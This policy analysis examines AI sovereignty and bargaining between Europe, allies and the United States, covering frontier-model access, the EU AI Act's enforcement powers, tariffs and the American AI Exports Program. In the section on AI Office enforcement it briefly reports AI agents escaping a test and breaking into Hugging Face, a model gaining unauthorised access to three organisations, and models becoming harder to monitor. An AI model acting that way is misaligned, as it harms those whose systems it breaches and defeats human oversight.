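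CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* argues that relying on Chinese models without much scrutiny replaces one dependency with another. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, but the supply of new ones may stop. Abecassis and colleagues expected security agencies to oppose the release of open models once the models became dangerous enough, and *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report that China may consider limits of its own. Anyone who plans to rely on free models from abroad has to assume that two governments will keep allowing their release.

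Leicht sees little reason for a country to pay for a domestic AI model that trails the frontier. He argues that if the United States restricts access to its best models, a model six months behind the public frontier won't replace them, and the restricted models will be harder to copy because outsiders can't see them. If the United States doesn't restrict access, the country can import the best models.

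In June, Washington withdrew two models for 18 days, which fits neither case. A model somewhat behind the frontier is a suitable backup for a hospital during such an interruption, just as a diesel generator is during a power cut, even though nobody would power a city with one. Leicht concedes that followers are useful in some ways and wants governments to encourage them through ordinary economic policy, but he objects to presenting them as sovereignty.

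Open models also need somewhere to run, which is the main difficulty for a "third stack", the proposal to combine open models with varied hardware and non-American clouds. Kaltheuner explains that customers choose the three big American clouds because the leading proprietary models come bundled with them, so European cloud companies see little demand for running large open models and don't build the capacity. That gives the next customer another reason to choose an American cloud. DeepL, a translation company in Cologne, trained its own models on European computers but still signed an agreement with Amazon's cloud business, because Amazon was the best choice for serving customers worldwide.

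The industry campaign EuroStack also argues that Europe has the technology and money for data centres but not enough customers to justify them, while American cloud companies can fill new ones with the customers they already have. A government can make up for the missing customers by becoming one itself, and the call for home-built AI then starts to affect agreements with the United States.

### What governments have paid for

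The European Commission presented its technology sovereignty package in early June, before the suspension. Its Cloud and AI Development Act aims to increase computing capacity in the EU and reduce dependence on foreign cloud and AI providers. The act was still a proposal in mid-November, according to *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's researchers. Euronews' *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception* (2026) reported the mixed response in June. In November, members of the Parliament pushed to rely less on foreign cloud companies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

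EU commitments for public AI computing total more than €20 billion, by the Oxford blueprint's count. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in June that the EU was unlikely to take equity stakes in AI developers, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). Leicht's project requires such stakes, since treasuries would carry most of the early risk and own the resulting company.

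A group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to have 15% of the world's AI compute by 2030, up from about 5%, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*. *Europe 2031* recommends a similar share by 2031, and Kaltheuner calculates that reaching it would add as much electricity demand as all of Germany had in 2024. Leicht's project would use roughly a tenth of that electricity. Building a frontier model takes much less electricity than hosting enough compute to run an economy on one, so a country could own a frontier model and still have to import most of its inference.

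In June Canada announced a plan to support other middle powers and friendly countries that want an alternative to the largest AI developers, the Associated Press reported. Its 2024 Sovereign AI Compute Strategy has a budget of about C$2 billion, much less than any of the sums above. Cohere, Canada's main AI company, has moved faster than the governments. The Toronto company bought the German developer Aleph Alpha earlier this year, and at the G7 its chief executive said he wanted "sovereign AI" partnerships with every member.

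South Korea has pledged far more than Canada, announcing $75 billion in public and private money for sovereign AI in June 2025. According to Chatham House, its lead strategist wants "full-stack" control, with no critical part in foreign hands, and freedom from what he calls the "neo-imperialism" of the American and Chinese technology race. The $75 billion is about 4% of South Korea's annual GDP, whereas Leicht's whole project would cost the EU, Canada and Australia about 2% of theirs. But a frontier developer costs as much in a small country as in a large one, so South Korea would still raise only 15% of the money Leicht's project needs.

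### How the demand gets into agreements

When a government funds a national champion, it creates a group of people who want to protect that investment. Any agreement that makes American models cheaper or easier to buy reduces the champion's chance of success. The French defence of Mistral during the AI Act talks showed how hard a government will fight for such a company, even one far from the frontier.

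The companies encourage the demand for AI built at home. In October the heads of Mistral and DeepL argued against giving up on frontier AI, and Mistral's Arthur Mensch warned that Europe would get "leftovers" (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). They may be right, but their companies would be among the first to receive any money spent on building AI in Europe.

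Allies also compete with one another for prestige. Leicht would spend $25 billion on buying teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere, then largely disregard the companies' existing structures and brands, because he thinks top researchers regard them as failed players. That may be sensible management, but it would mean asking French voters who want French AI to give up Mistral in exchange for a share of a laboratory with staff in several countries and perhaps a Canadian in charge. People who demand AI "built at home" may not accept that AI built by a coalition qualifies.

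A champion also needs customers, and public contracts are the easiest way to supply them. Suppose a law requires ministries to prefer European AI for sensitive work, but the government has promised American suppliers equal treatment in an access agreement. If an American model scores highest when a hospital invites bids, choosing a European model would break the agreement, and choosing the American one would break the law. The government could exempt sensitive contracts from the agreement, but it would then have to agree with the Americans on which contracts are sensitive, and ministries and suppliers would have their own views on that.

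Some organisations, mostly from outside the EU, already call the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act discriminatory, according to the European Parliament's briefing. Leicht's project would make this dispute worse. He says the coalition might have to push private companies, too, towards its models even where American ones were available, because he sees no other way for the project and the coalition's industries to start strengthening each other.

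Preferences of this kind can also harm the buyers. In the fictional scenario of Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026), Germany and France propose to require European AI for critical public work. A wave of ransomware then hits hardest the organisations that switched early, because their defences are behind the frontier. The scenario is not evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. A minister who signs a procurement preference to please supporters of autarky will be responsible for any weaker software that public services such as hospitals use as a result.

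The demand also makes allies targets for separate offers. Leicht expects the United States to use data-centre investment and exemptions from export controls to tempt members away from any coalition. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join one, partly because they depend on American security guarantees.

Washington could end a joint project for much less than the project is worth to its members. Suppose five countries each put in $100 billion, and each would gain $200 billion if the project succeeded. With all five taking part, the chance of success is 60%, so each expects to get back $120 billion, a profit of $20 billion each and $100 billion in total. Washington then offers one country a package worth $25 billion to leave, and it accepts. The other four must now pay $125 billion each, and the chance of success drops to perhaps 30%, which lowers each country's expected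 return to $60 billion. They leave too, and the project ends.

Leicht proposes that members commit most of their contributions early and irrevocably. In the example, a country that has already paid its $100 billion would lose the whole expected return of $120 billion by leaving, so Washington would have to offer more than that. The same commitment would make a later agreement with the United States harder to sign, because governments that cannot recover their money will not want to open their markets to the project's strongest competitors.

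### When an alternative improves the deal

So far the demand for home-built AI has looked like an obstacle to agreement. It can also get an ally better terms.

Suppose access to a frontier model is worth $100 million a year to a country's health service and costs the developer $10 million a year to provide. If the country has no substitute, any price between $10 million and $100 million leaves both sides better off, and splitting the difference gives a price of $55 million. If the country has a weaker model of its own, worth $60 million a year to the health service, it will pay at most $40 million for the better one. Splitting the difference then gives a price of $25 million, so having the weaker model lowers the price by $30 million a year, even if the health service never uses it.

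This is the best reply to Leicht's claim that a country with secure access doesn't need a follower. But the saving doesn't depend on who built the substitute. A Chinese or American open-weight model that does the same work would lower the price by the same amount, and it is free to download. A government that wants only bargaining power should fund tests of open models and servers to run them before it funds training new ones.

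National pride can turn the advantage into a loss. Suppose ministers have praised the domestic model so much that parliament thinks it is worth $95 million. Parliament will then pay at most $5 million for the American one, but the developer won't accept less than $10 million, so the talks fail. The health service is left with a model worth $60 million, when it could have had one worth $100 million for $25 million. In Putnam's terms, the people who must ratify the deal have overestimated how well they can manage without it.

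guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, a short reply to Leicht, wants allies to bargain together before they build anything. They would pool the parts of the AI supply chain that they control, such as Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory, Japanese equipment and Canadian and Norwegian energy, and use them to negotiate for access. If the coalition held together but the United States remained unreliable, its members could go on to build the $500 billion project. If the coalition fell apart, they would have learned that cheaply.

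The essay concedes that the Netherlands has gained almost nothing from controlling ASML, because the United States can retaliate in security, finance and trade, but it suggests that a group could withstand more pressure than one country can. The sequence has another weakness, which is that Leicht's project needs those same supply-chain threats to keep American chips coming. The Stanford and Carnegie memo warned that such leverage may work only once, so a coalition that used it to win access to models might have little leverage left when the project had to order its 3 million chips.

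### How much to pay for access

Some of the strongest opponents of access deals don't want a European frontier model either. Caffarra (2026), in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects mainly to what Europe would have to give in exchange. Cristina Caffarra is a competition economist and a founder of EuroStack, which accepts that Europe won't produce a challenger to the American frontier models. She criticises *Europe 2031*, which would let American companies build data centres in Europe in return for guaranteed access, and a later essay by Leicht, which suggests pairing American models with European factories.

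She agrees that Europe needs more compute but asks why American cloud companies should build it, when open-weight models have narrowed the gap and could run elsewhere. Her main argument is that once a factory adopts an American model, it has to give the model the company's processes, trade secrets, prices and correspondence to make it useful. The factory then reorganises itself around the model and the cloud that comes with it.

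At that point, Caffarra argues, the factory has lost its bargaining power. The profits from a partnership go to whoever can more easily walk away, and a company that has rebuilt its production around one supplier can't easily leave. A contract won't protect it for long, because circumstances change and the stronger side will want new terms. She thinks Europe has already made this mistake with search engines and app stores, where businesses that depended on American platforms expected a fair share and didn't get one. In an earlier version, *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, she concludes that Europe must build its own stack.

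*Europe 2031* hasn't answered the November article, but Negele addressed much the same argument in his debate with Kaltheuner in July. He said anybody, including Europeans, should be allowed to build data centres in Europe. European companies currently aren't building enough, and investors will fund compute somewhere, so it is better for Europe if they fund it in Europe. He also thinks compute stays valuable if models become cheap and interchangeable, because a country still needs chips to run them. Above all, a government with large American data centres on its territory could threaten to shut them down if Washington cut off its access to models.

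Europe 2031's summary adds the condition that the infrastructure must stay under European jurisdiction, which Caffarra's account of the bargain leaves out. EuroStack doubts that any promise of access would hold against an American executive order. Kaltheuner makes the related point that Europeans wrongly believed they bought too much Russian oil for a conflict to make economic sense for Russia.

Caffarra also suspects that American technology companies are behind the proposals. Europe 2031 (2026) states that it took no money from the AI industry and that most contributors worked in their free time. It also says Leicht's advice "heavily shaped" the storyline, so his essays and the scenario shouldn't count as two independent opinions. Negele had signed the Oxford blueprint, which said a partnership of countries could reach the frontier, but the scenario's summary now describes Europe as unlikely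 to still be able to compete in large language models.

Caffarra's argument about lock-in is sound where AI is deeply integrated into industrial production, but weaker elsewhere. A car plant that has rebuilt its production line around one AI model may need years to change supplier, but a ministry that uses a model to summarise documents can switch in weeks if it owns the software around it. A European supplier could also raise prices on a locked-in factory, just as an American one could, although European courts would have more power over the company and more of the profits would stay in Europe.

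The force of Negele's threat to shut down data centres depends on whom they serve. If a data centre in Spain mostly answers questions from Americans, a Spanish order to close it would hurt customers in the United States. If it mostly serves Spanish hospitals and banks, closing it in response to a loss of access would reduce Spain's own access further. American companies have a commercial reason to put compute near the people who use it, so a European government that wants this leverage would have to negotiate for data centres that serve foreigners. It would then have to explain to its voters why those data centres should get scarce electricity.

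## Regulation as a source of bargaining power

A government with no frontier model and few data centres can still decide whether foreign companies may sell AI in its market, and on what terms. The EU is the best test of how much bargaining power this gives. It has about 450 million consumers and a detailed AI law, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce that law against the companies that make frontier models.

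### The Brussels effect

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread to other countries without a treaty. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules. If selling two versions of a product costs more than following the stricter European rules everywhere, the company will sell the European version to everyone. When the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, for instance, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its customers worldwide.

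Bradford's 2020 book *The Brussels Effect* lists five conditions for a market's rules to spread beyond its borders. The market must be large, and its regulator must be able to enforce rules and want strict ones. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as sales to consumers. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to treat the regulated market separately.

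AI meets some of these conditions better than others. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) puts the American share of European chatbot traffic at more than 95%, so American companies have a lot to lose in Europe. The EU's ability to enforce its rules is less certain. Campaigners and researchers argued in an open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs ways to check those declarations.

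The last condition holds for only some AI rules. A developer trains a frontier model once, so a safety test that it runs to satisfy EU rules also protects users in the United States. But the developer can easily delay the model's release in Europe or withhold it there. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU the versions of its Llama models that can read images, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

The Brussels effect also differs somewhat from bargaining power. It works when companies treat a rule as fixed and adapt to it, whereas the EU can bargain with a rule only if it is willing to relax it.

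### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, summarise their training data, respect EU copyright law and inform the companies that build on their models. It sets stricter duties for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to European Commission guidance, they must tell the Commission when they know they are building such a model, and must assess and reduce its "systemic risks". Nagrath cites a count of 12 developers that have probably crossed the threshold, of which seven are American and one is European.

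These duties began in August 2025, but for a year the Commission could do little more than talk to the companies about them. Many of the companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. On 2 August 2026 the Commission got its enforcement powers, which it uses through its AI Office. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) lists the main ones:

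- It can demand information and documents.
- It can get access to a model to evaluate it.
- It can order a developer to correct a breach or reduce a risk.
- It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The evaluations can extend to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, which ranks these powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI. As a last resort, the Commission can have a model taken off the European market.

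### When a company stays

A company will stay in a market as long as its profit there exceeds the cost of following the rules plus the fines it expects to pay. Suppose an American developer makes €1 billion a year in the EU before either of these costs. Compliance costs it €100 million a year. Its worldwide turnover is €30 billion, so the largest possible fine is €900 million, and it thinks it has a 10% chance of getting that fine each year. Its expected fines are €90 million a year, so it expects to earn €810 million a year by staying.

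The EU could make its rules much more expensive to follow without driving this company out. If compliance costs tripled to €300 million, the company would still earn €610 million.

That assumes the company has enough chips to serve every customer who will pay. If it doesn't, the chips it uses for European customers can't serve customers elsewhere. Suppose those chips would earn €700 million a year in other countries. Staying in Europe is then worth only €110 million more than leaving, and the company would leave if its compliance costs tripled. If the chips would earn €900 million elsewhere, the company should leave even under the existing rules, although its European business is profitable.

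The company can also keep selling its older models in Europe and hold back a new one. Suppose it has spare chips again, and the new model would add €400 million to its European profit in the first year. Waiting six months would cost about €200 million. The company will wait if an immediate release would add more than €200 million in testing costs and expected fines, which is far less than the €810 million needed to make it leave. A regulator that watches only whether companies leave will therefore overestimate how strict it can be before Europeans lose access to the newest models.

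An American export ban makes these calculations irrelevant, because the company can't sell in Europe whatever the EU's rules are. Even repealing the AI Act wouldn't restore the EU's access to the model.

| Situation | What the European sale is worth to the company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spare chips | €810 million a year | It stays |
| Chips that would earn €700 million elsewhere | €110 million a year | It stays, but a modest new cost would drive it out |
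| Chips that would earn €900 million elsewhere | Minus €90 million a year | It leaves |
| New model that could come six months late | €200 million for releasing now | It waits if releasing now costs more than that |
| American export ban | Nothing | It cannot sell |

American law affects the first of these results too. In September, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, argued that the United States is arriving at similar protections through its courts and state laws (Stan 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). If she is right, European rules add less to American companies' costs than they seem to. A developer that would have to do half the compliance work for California anyway spends only €50 million extra for Europe.

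### Leverage over a company and over its government

The EU's power over Anthropic did not help it regain access to Fable 5 in June 2026. The Commission could threaten to fine Anthropic for breaking European law, but the company had withdrawn the model to comply with American law, and the AI Act gives the Commission no authority over the US commerce secretary.

The EU can hope that companies will pass its pressure on to Washington. In the example, a permanent export ban would cost the developer €810 million a year, so it has good reason to lobby against one. But a company that has just paid a large European fine will probably ask Washington to protect it from Brussels.

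Washington's leverage over the EU is different because tariffs can hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. The EU sells the United States roughly €500 billion of goods a year. Each extra percentage point of tariff on those goods could cost up to €5 billion a year, shared between American importers and European exporters. If the Commission fines a technology company, the American response may fall on carmakers and steelworks. In Putnam's terms, this brings new groups into the domestic argument, since a carmaker that had no opinion on the AI Act may start asking its government to give way.

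### American pressure since 2025

President Trump issued a memorandum in February 2025 warning that the United States would investigate digital taxes and regulations that discriminated against American companies, and would respond with tariffs. That summer his officials invited allies to buy American AI while criticising their digital rules as unfair trade barriers. Scott (2025), in *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance*, thought this combination was driving even close allies to reconsider their options. In August Trump threatened countries that tax digital services with higher tariffs and with export restrictions on advanced technology and chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025). The chip threat matters most for AI agreements because a dispute about taxing online shops could interrupt a data centre's hardware supply.

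By then the EU and the United States had reached a trade deal at Turnberry, Trump's golf resort in Scotland. The EU would drop most tariffs on American industrial goods, and the United States would cap its tariffs on most European exports at 15%. They also promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", a phrase each side could interpret differently. The European Parliament approved the tariff changes by 440 votes to 151 in June 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* that the United States had already tied further tariff relief to enforcement of the EU's digital laws.

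Most of the pressure has concerned the Digital Markets Act rather than the AI Act. The Digital Markets Act limits how the largest platforms may treat competitors. In July, 25 Republican members of Congress urged Trump to act against the EU's digital rules. They dismissed the talks with Brussels as a "delay tactic" and named companies he could target in return, including Volkswagen, Airbus and Ikea, according to Euronews' *Google fine ‘creates uncertainty’ for EU-US trade deal, US Trade Representative says* (2026).

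The same week, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Reuters' *Trump says US to launch EU probe over 'illegal' Google fine* reports that Trump called the fine illegal and announced an investigation under Section 301 of the US Trade Act. Section 301 lets the government impose tariffs on countries whose practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory. Three days later, the investigation was still not on the official list, according to Brandsit's *The dispute over Google could trigger another trade war* (2026).

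In October the United States repeated that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act. The Commission passed this warning on to national governments, according to a Politico report that Penfrat (2026) quoted.

In November the US trade representative proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods under Section 301, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). USTR (2026) based the proposal on excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies, not on the EU's digital rules. This makes it riskier for the EU to trade those rules for tariff relief, because the United States could still impose a tariff on other grounds.

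### The technology dialogue

The two sides have also tried to talk. In June Handelsblatt reported that Virkkunen would be responsible for drawing Washington into a dialogue about the EU's digital cases against American companies (*EU-Kommissarin Virkkunen soll Digital-Dialog mit USA führen*, 2026). On 1 July, the day after the United States lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, an EU delegation was in America to settle what the dialogue would cover and how often the two sides would meet. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* listed frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity as likely subjects. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said, however, that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

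Staying within that limit will be difficult. If a commissioner discusses both access to models and cases against American companies with the same officials, they can link the two without writing it down.

Mistrust makes the talks even harder. In *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, Scott (2026) argues that the two sides have moved closer on AI governance and child safety, but that neither can risk admitting it in public. He traces the European mistrust mainly to Trump's attempt to acquire Greenland in early 2026. If he is right, a concession on digital rules would do little to repair relations.

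### What the EU conceded, delayed and enforced

| Subject | What the EU did | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs on American industrial goods | Conceded | Parliament has approved the removal of most of them |
| AI Act rules for high-risk systems | Delayed | They start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
| AI Act rules for general-purpose models | Kept to the timetable | The Commission can enforce them, but has so far only asked questions |
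| Digital Markets Act | Enforced | Google has been fined €890 million |

The rules for high-risk systems, which are used in areas such as health care, policing and hiring, were due in August 2026. They have been delayed, and the new dates appear in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The delay is a poor example of American pressure working, because European industry and Chancellor Merz wanted lighter rules for their own reasons. It also benefited American companies, which according to Nagrath built most of the high-risk systems used in Europe. The EU therefore gave the United States something it wanted and is not known to have received anything in return.

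The Commission has gone ahead with the rules for frontier models, though slowly. It first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The AI Office's next requests concerned two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The office wrote to both companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

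Uuk relays a report that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

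A case might fail in court because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. If the courts rule that it doesn't, the EU will have less leverage over frontier developers than its listed powers suggest, because some of the most dangerous behaviour may occur before a model goes on sale.

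The evidence so far is that the EU will enforce its digital laws even when threatened, at least against Google. Nobody yet knows whether it would enforce them against a company whose models European hospitals and banks want to keep using. If the Commission opens its investigations in January, they will start just as Washington is deciding on the 15% tariff.

### The American complaint and the European reply

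Nagrath, writing for the think tank ITIF, argues that the AI Act is expensive and that American companies bear a disproportionate share of the expense because they supply most of the models and high-risk systems in Europe. Chinese companies have a tiny share of the European market, so they can spend the money on innovation instead. She wants the EU to simplify its rules and work more closely with Washington.

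Her most concrete evidence is the Act's fines, which are capped at a percentage of a company's worldwide turnover, including turnover unrelated to AI. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while its AI business brought in about $13 billion a year. She cites the Act's highest ceiling of 7%, which for Microsoft would be $19.7 billion, more than a year of its AI revenue. But that ceiling is for banned practices, such as social scoring. The ceiling for breaches of the general-purpose model rules is 3%, or about $8.5 billion.

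That is still about two-thirds of Microsoft's AI revenue, so Nagrath has a point about diversified companies. The point hardly applies to OpenAI or Anthropic, which earn nearly all their money from AI. These are also maximum fines, and the Commission has not yet fined anyone under the general-purpose rules.

The charge of discrimination is harder to judge. The Act's thresholds depend on the type of model and the computation used to train it, and a Chinese developer with a large European business would have the same duties as an American one. But a neutral rule can still fall mainly on foreigners, and politicians may find it easier to vote for costs that foreigners will pay. The French campaign to protect Mistral during the AI Act negotiations supports both sides, because European companies also expected the rules to hurt them, and at least one government became much less keen on strict rules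 when a domestic company faced that risk.

European officials reply that these are democratic laws. When Trump threatened countries that have digital taxes in August 2025, Commission spokeswoman Paula Pinho called it a "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity on EU territory in ways "consistent with our democratic values". This is a good answer to the claim that the EU has no business regulating American companies that sell in Europe, but it doesn't address Nagrath's argument about cost, because a parliament can pass an expensive or badly designed law by a large majority.

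### Britain and the Tech Prosperity Deal

Britain has a much smaller market than the EU and has been more willing to discuss its rules. In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, an informal memorandum in which they promised joint AI research, exports of data centres and AI models, shared AI standards, and cooperation on nuclear energy and quantum technology. Alongside the deal, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google announced £31 billion of investment, mostly in AI infrastructure.

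The UK-US tech deal stalled within months. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) lists the three main disputes as British restrictions on American farm products, online safety rules and the Digital Services Tax, none of which was about AI.

Britain's digital services tax takes 2% of what search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to companies with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and more than £25 million of it from British users. The first £25 million is exempt, so a company that earns £1 billion from British users pays £19.5 million. That is small for such a company, but the US government worries that other countries will copy the tax. In June 2026 Trump threatened 100% tariffs on EU countries planning similar taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff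 For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

The online safety dispute may be harder to settle than the one over tax. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content and protect children, and some American politicians regard such laws as censorship. A government can lower a tax by half a percentage point, but it would struggle to justify to parents trading away part of a child safety law.

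Talks on the deal resumed in February 2026 but produced no agreement on the tax or online safety. In August the administration warned that its threat of 100% tariffs on Britain was "not a bluff", and Andy Burnham's new government signalled that it might reconsider the tax, according to *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026). Politico reported that Britain would replace the tax only once a global solution was in place.

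In September, Burnham came under pressure from the other side when civil society groups urged him, in a letter published as Tax Justice UK's *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies. If he did both, the tax would become a direct obstacle to an AI agreement.

In late October the deal's future was still uncertain. Companies had abandoned some of their investment pledges, and Kirkwood describes the British public as largely opposed to the data centres that the deal depends on. Britain would therefore be giving up all or part of a law in exchange for a memorandum that doesn't bind the United States and investments that companies can cancel. Avoiding a 100% tariff might still justify that concession, but it wouldn't make Britain's access to AI more secure.

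### The dilemma

A government that refuses to trade its rules has less to offer. The EU can still offer money, electricity and lithography machines in a negotiation about access to frontier models, but not relief from the rules that American officials complain about most. Regnier's refusal may still be good tactics, because a small win-set can help a negotiator if the other side believes it is real. The delay to the high-risk rules makes the EU's small win-set harder to believe in, because it showed that the EU will change the AI Act when enough Europeans want it to.

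A government that does trade away its rules can use them as leverage only once. Suppose the EU stopped evaluating American models in return for access parity. If Washington suspended a model a year later, the EU could threaten to resume the evaluations, but doing so might take years. The EU took more than five years to go from first proposing the AI Act to having enforceable rules for frontier models, while the American order in June took effect within hours.

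Because access can end faster than the EU can restore its evaluations, giving them up for access could leave the EU worse off. Suppose access parity is worth €1 billion a year to the EU, and doing without the evaluations costs it €300 million a year in extra risk. If access ends after one year and the EU needs five more years to restore the evaluations, it gains €1 billion and loses €1.8 billion over the six years. Access would have to last a little over two years for the EU to break even.

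The Commission could avoid part of this problem by offering softer enforcement. It decides which cases to open first, how long companies get to answer and how much weight to give American safety tests. It can relax enforcement without a new law and tighten it again within weeks, so it would give up much less than by repealing a rule. American officials have asked for softer enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, which suggests they would value such a concession.

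But leniency is hard to write into an agreement, and other people notice it. In July, members of the European Parliament from several parties asked the Commission to enforce the Digital Markets Act against Google faster. The signatories of the open letter that Uuk describes want the Commission to follow up its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic with every step the AI Act allows, up to fines and removal from the market. If the Commission dropped those cases soon after a tariff threat, these critics would accuse it of surrender.

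EU courts can annul a decision when an institution has used a power for a purpose other than the one the law gave it. The European Commission would run that risk if it opened a case against a company in order to have something to trade. An official who told US officials that an investigation might be dropped in return for better access to models would be giving the company's lawyers their best argument for annulment.

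## American demands on allies and the dispute over Pax Silica

Like the EU, the United States refuses to negotiate over its rules. It makes the same three demands as its allies: AI built by Americans, control over who uses American chips and models, and freedom from other countries' rules.

### The three demands in American policy

President Trump's Executive Order 14320 of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, through which the government helps American companies sell AI abroad. The order aims, as quoted by CyberScoop, to "ensure that American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide" and to "secure our continued technological dominance". An ally that demands home-built AI usually wants to supply itself, but the United States already builds most of the best models, so it demands that other countries use them too.

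The demand for control was plain in June 2026, when the Commerce Department stopped all foreigners from using two American models. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the department issued a rule in November that restricts AI chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. These data centres can rent their chips to other companies, so an exporter may know who bought the chips without knowing who uses them.

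Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A year later the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House pledge to keep their AI under control. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) points out that the pledge has no legal force, while the EU can fine the same companies for breaking its rules. American negotiators can now cite the pledge as a reason for the EU to relax those rules, but the European Commission can't enforce it.

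Washington can reject global governance and still want American "governance models" adopted worldwide because it seems to object to institutions that could overrule it. It clearly doesn't object to every international text about AI rules, since 35 governments signed the American statement in favour of pro-growth AI policies in June. That statement is non-binding, so it can't overrule Washington. Many allies would also object to institutions that could overrule their own right to regulate.

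The demands for control and regulatory freedom leave some room for compromise, because two governments can share control of an off switch or recognise each other's safety tests. The demands for home-built AI are harder to reconcile. If a German ministry wants one main model for its records system, either an American or a German company gets the contract.

### What the exports programme offers

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out which groups of companies, called consortia, can apply and what they must sell. Consortia bid to have their package put on an official menu that American diplomats show to foreign buyers. The lead company must be American and have its main office in the United States. A foreign company's American subsidiary can't be the lead. Other members can be foreign, but not from "countries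 of concern" such as China.

A full-stack package must cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or education. It does not have to include electricity, so the host country may have to find the power itself, although a consortium may describe the energy its package would need.

At least 51% of the hardware's value should come from the United States. If a package contains $1 billion of hardware and $600 million of that value comes from work done in Taiwan, American content is at most 40%. The department may ask the consortium to change the package, but it can also approve it unchanged. A strict test would have caused trouble for American companies because they rely on TSMC's factories.

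Americans must also own and control at least 51% of any company whose model is in the package. There are two ways around this rule, and they offer quite different things to an ally with its own AI company.

The better-known exception is the "national champions" initiative. If the commerce secretary decides that it serves the American national interest, a foreign company can provide the model or be the main hardware supplier, but only in its home country. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, gives the example of a package for France with Mistral's models on American hardware. Mistral could not use the exception to sell in Germany or Canada. This is a poor offer for a company that needs foreign customers to fund its next model.

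The other exception lets a package include an open-weight model from a foreign developer, as long as the developer has no links to a country of concern and an American company deploys, secures and supports the model. A package for Germany could therefore contain a downloadable Mistral model that an American company runs. This might please Germans who want European AI, but it would do little for those who worry about who can switch it off.

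Packages on the menu get help from American diplomats, priority in export licence reviews, and referrals to federal lenders. Consortia can ask for loans, guarantees, equity investment or insurance against political risk, and each agency decides under its own rules. *Allies and partners*, an Atlantic Council brief (Scott and Pan, 2026), reports that in February 2026 Kratsios announced new financing through the World Bank, the Export-Import Bank and the American development finance agency, and a "tech corps" to help partner countries use AI in public services. But a place on the menu guarantees neither money nor an export licence, so a foreign ministry could choose a package that the American government had recommended and still be refused the chips.

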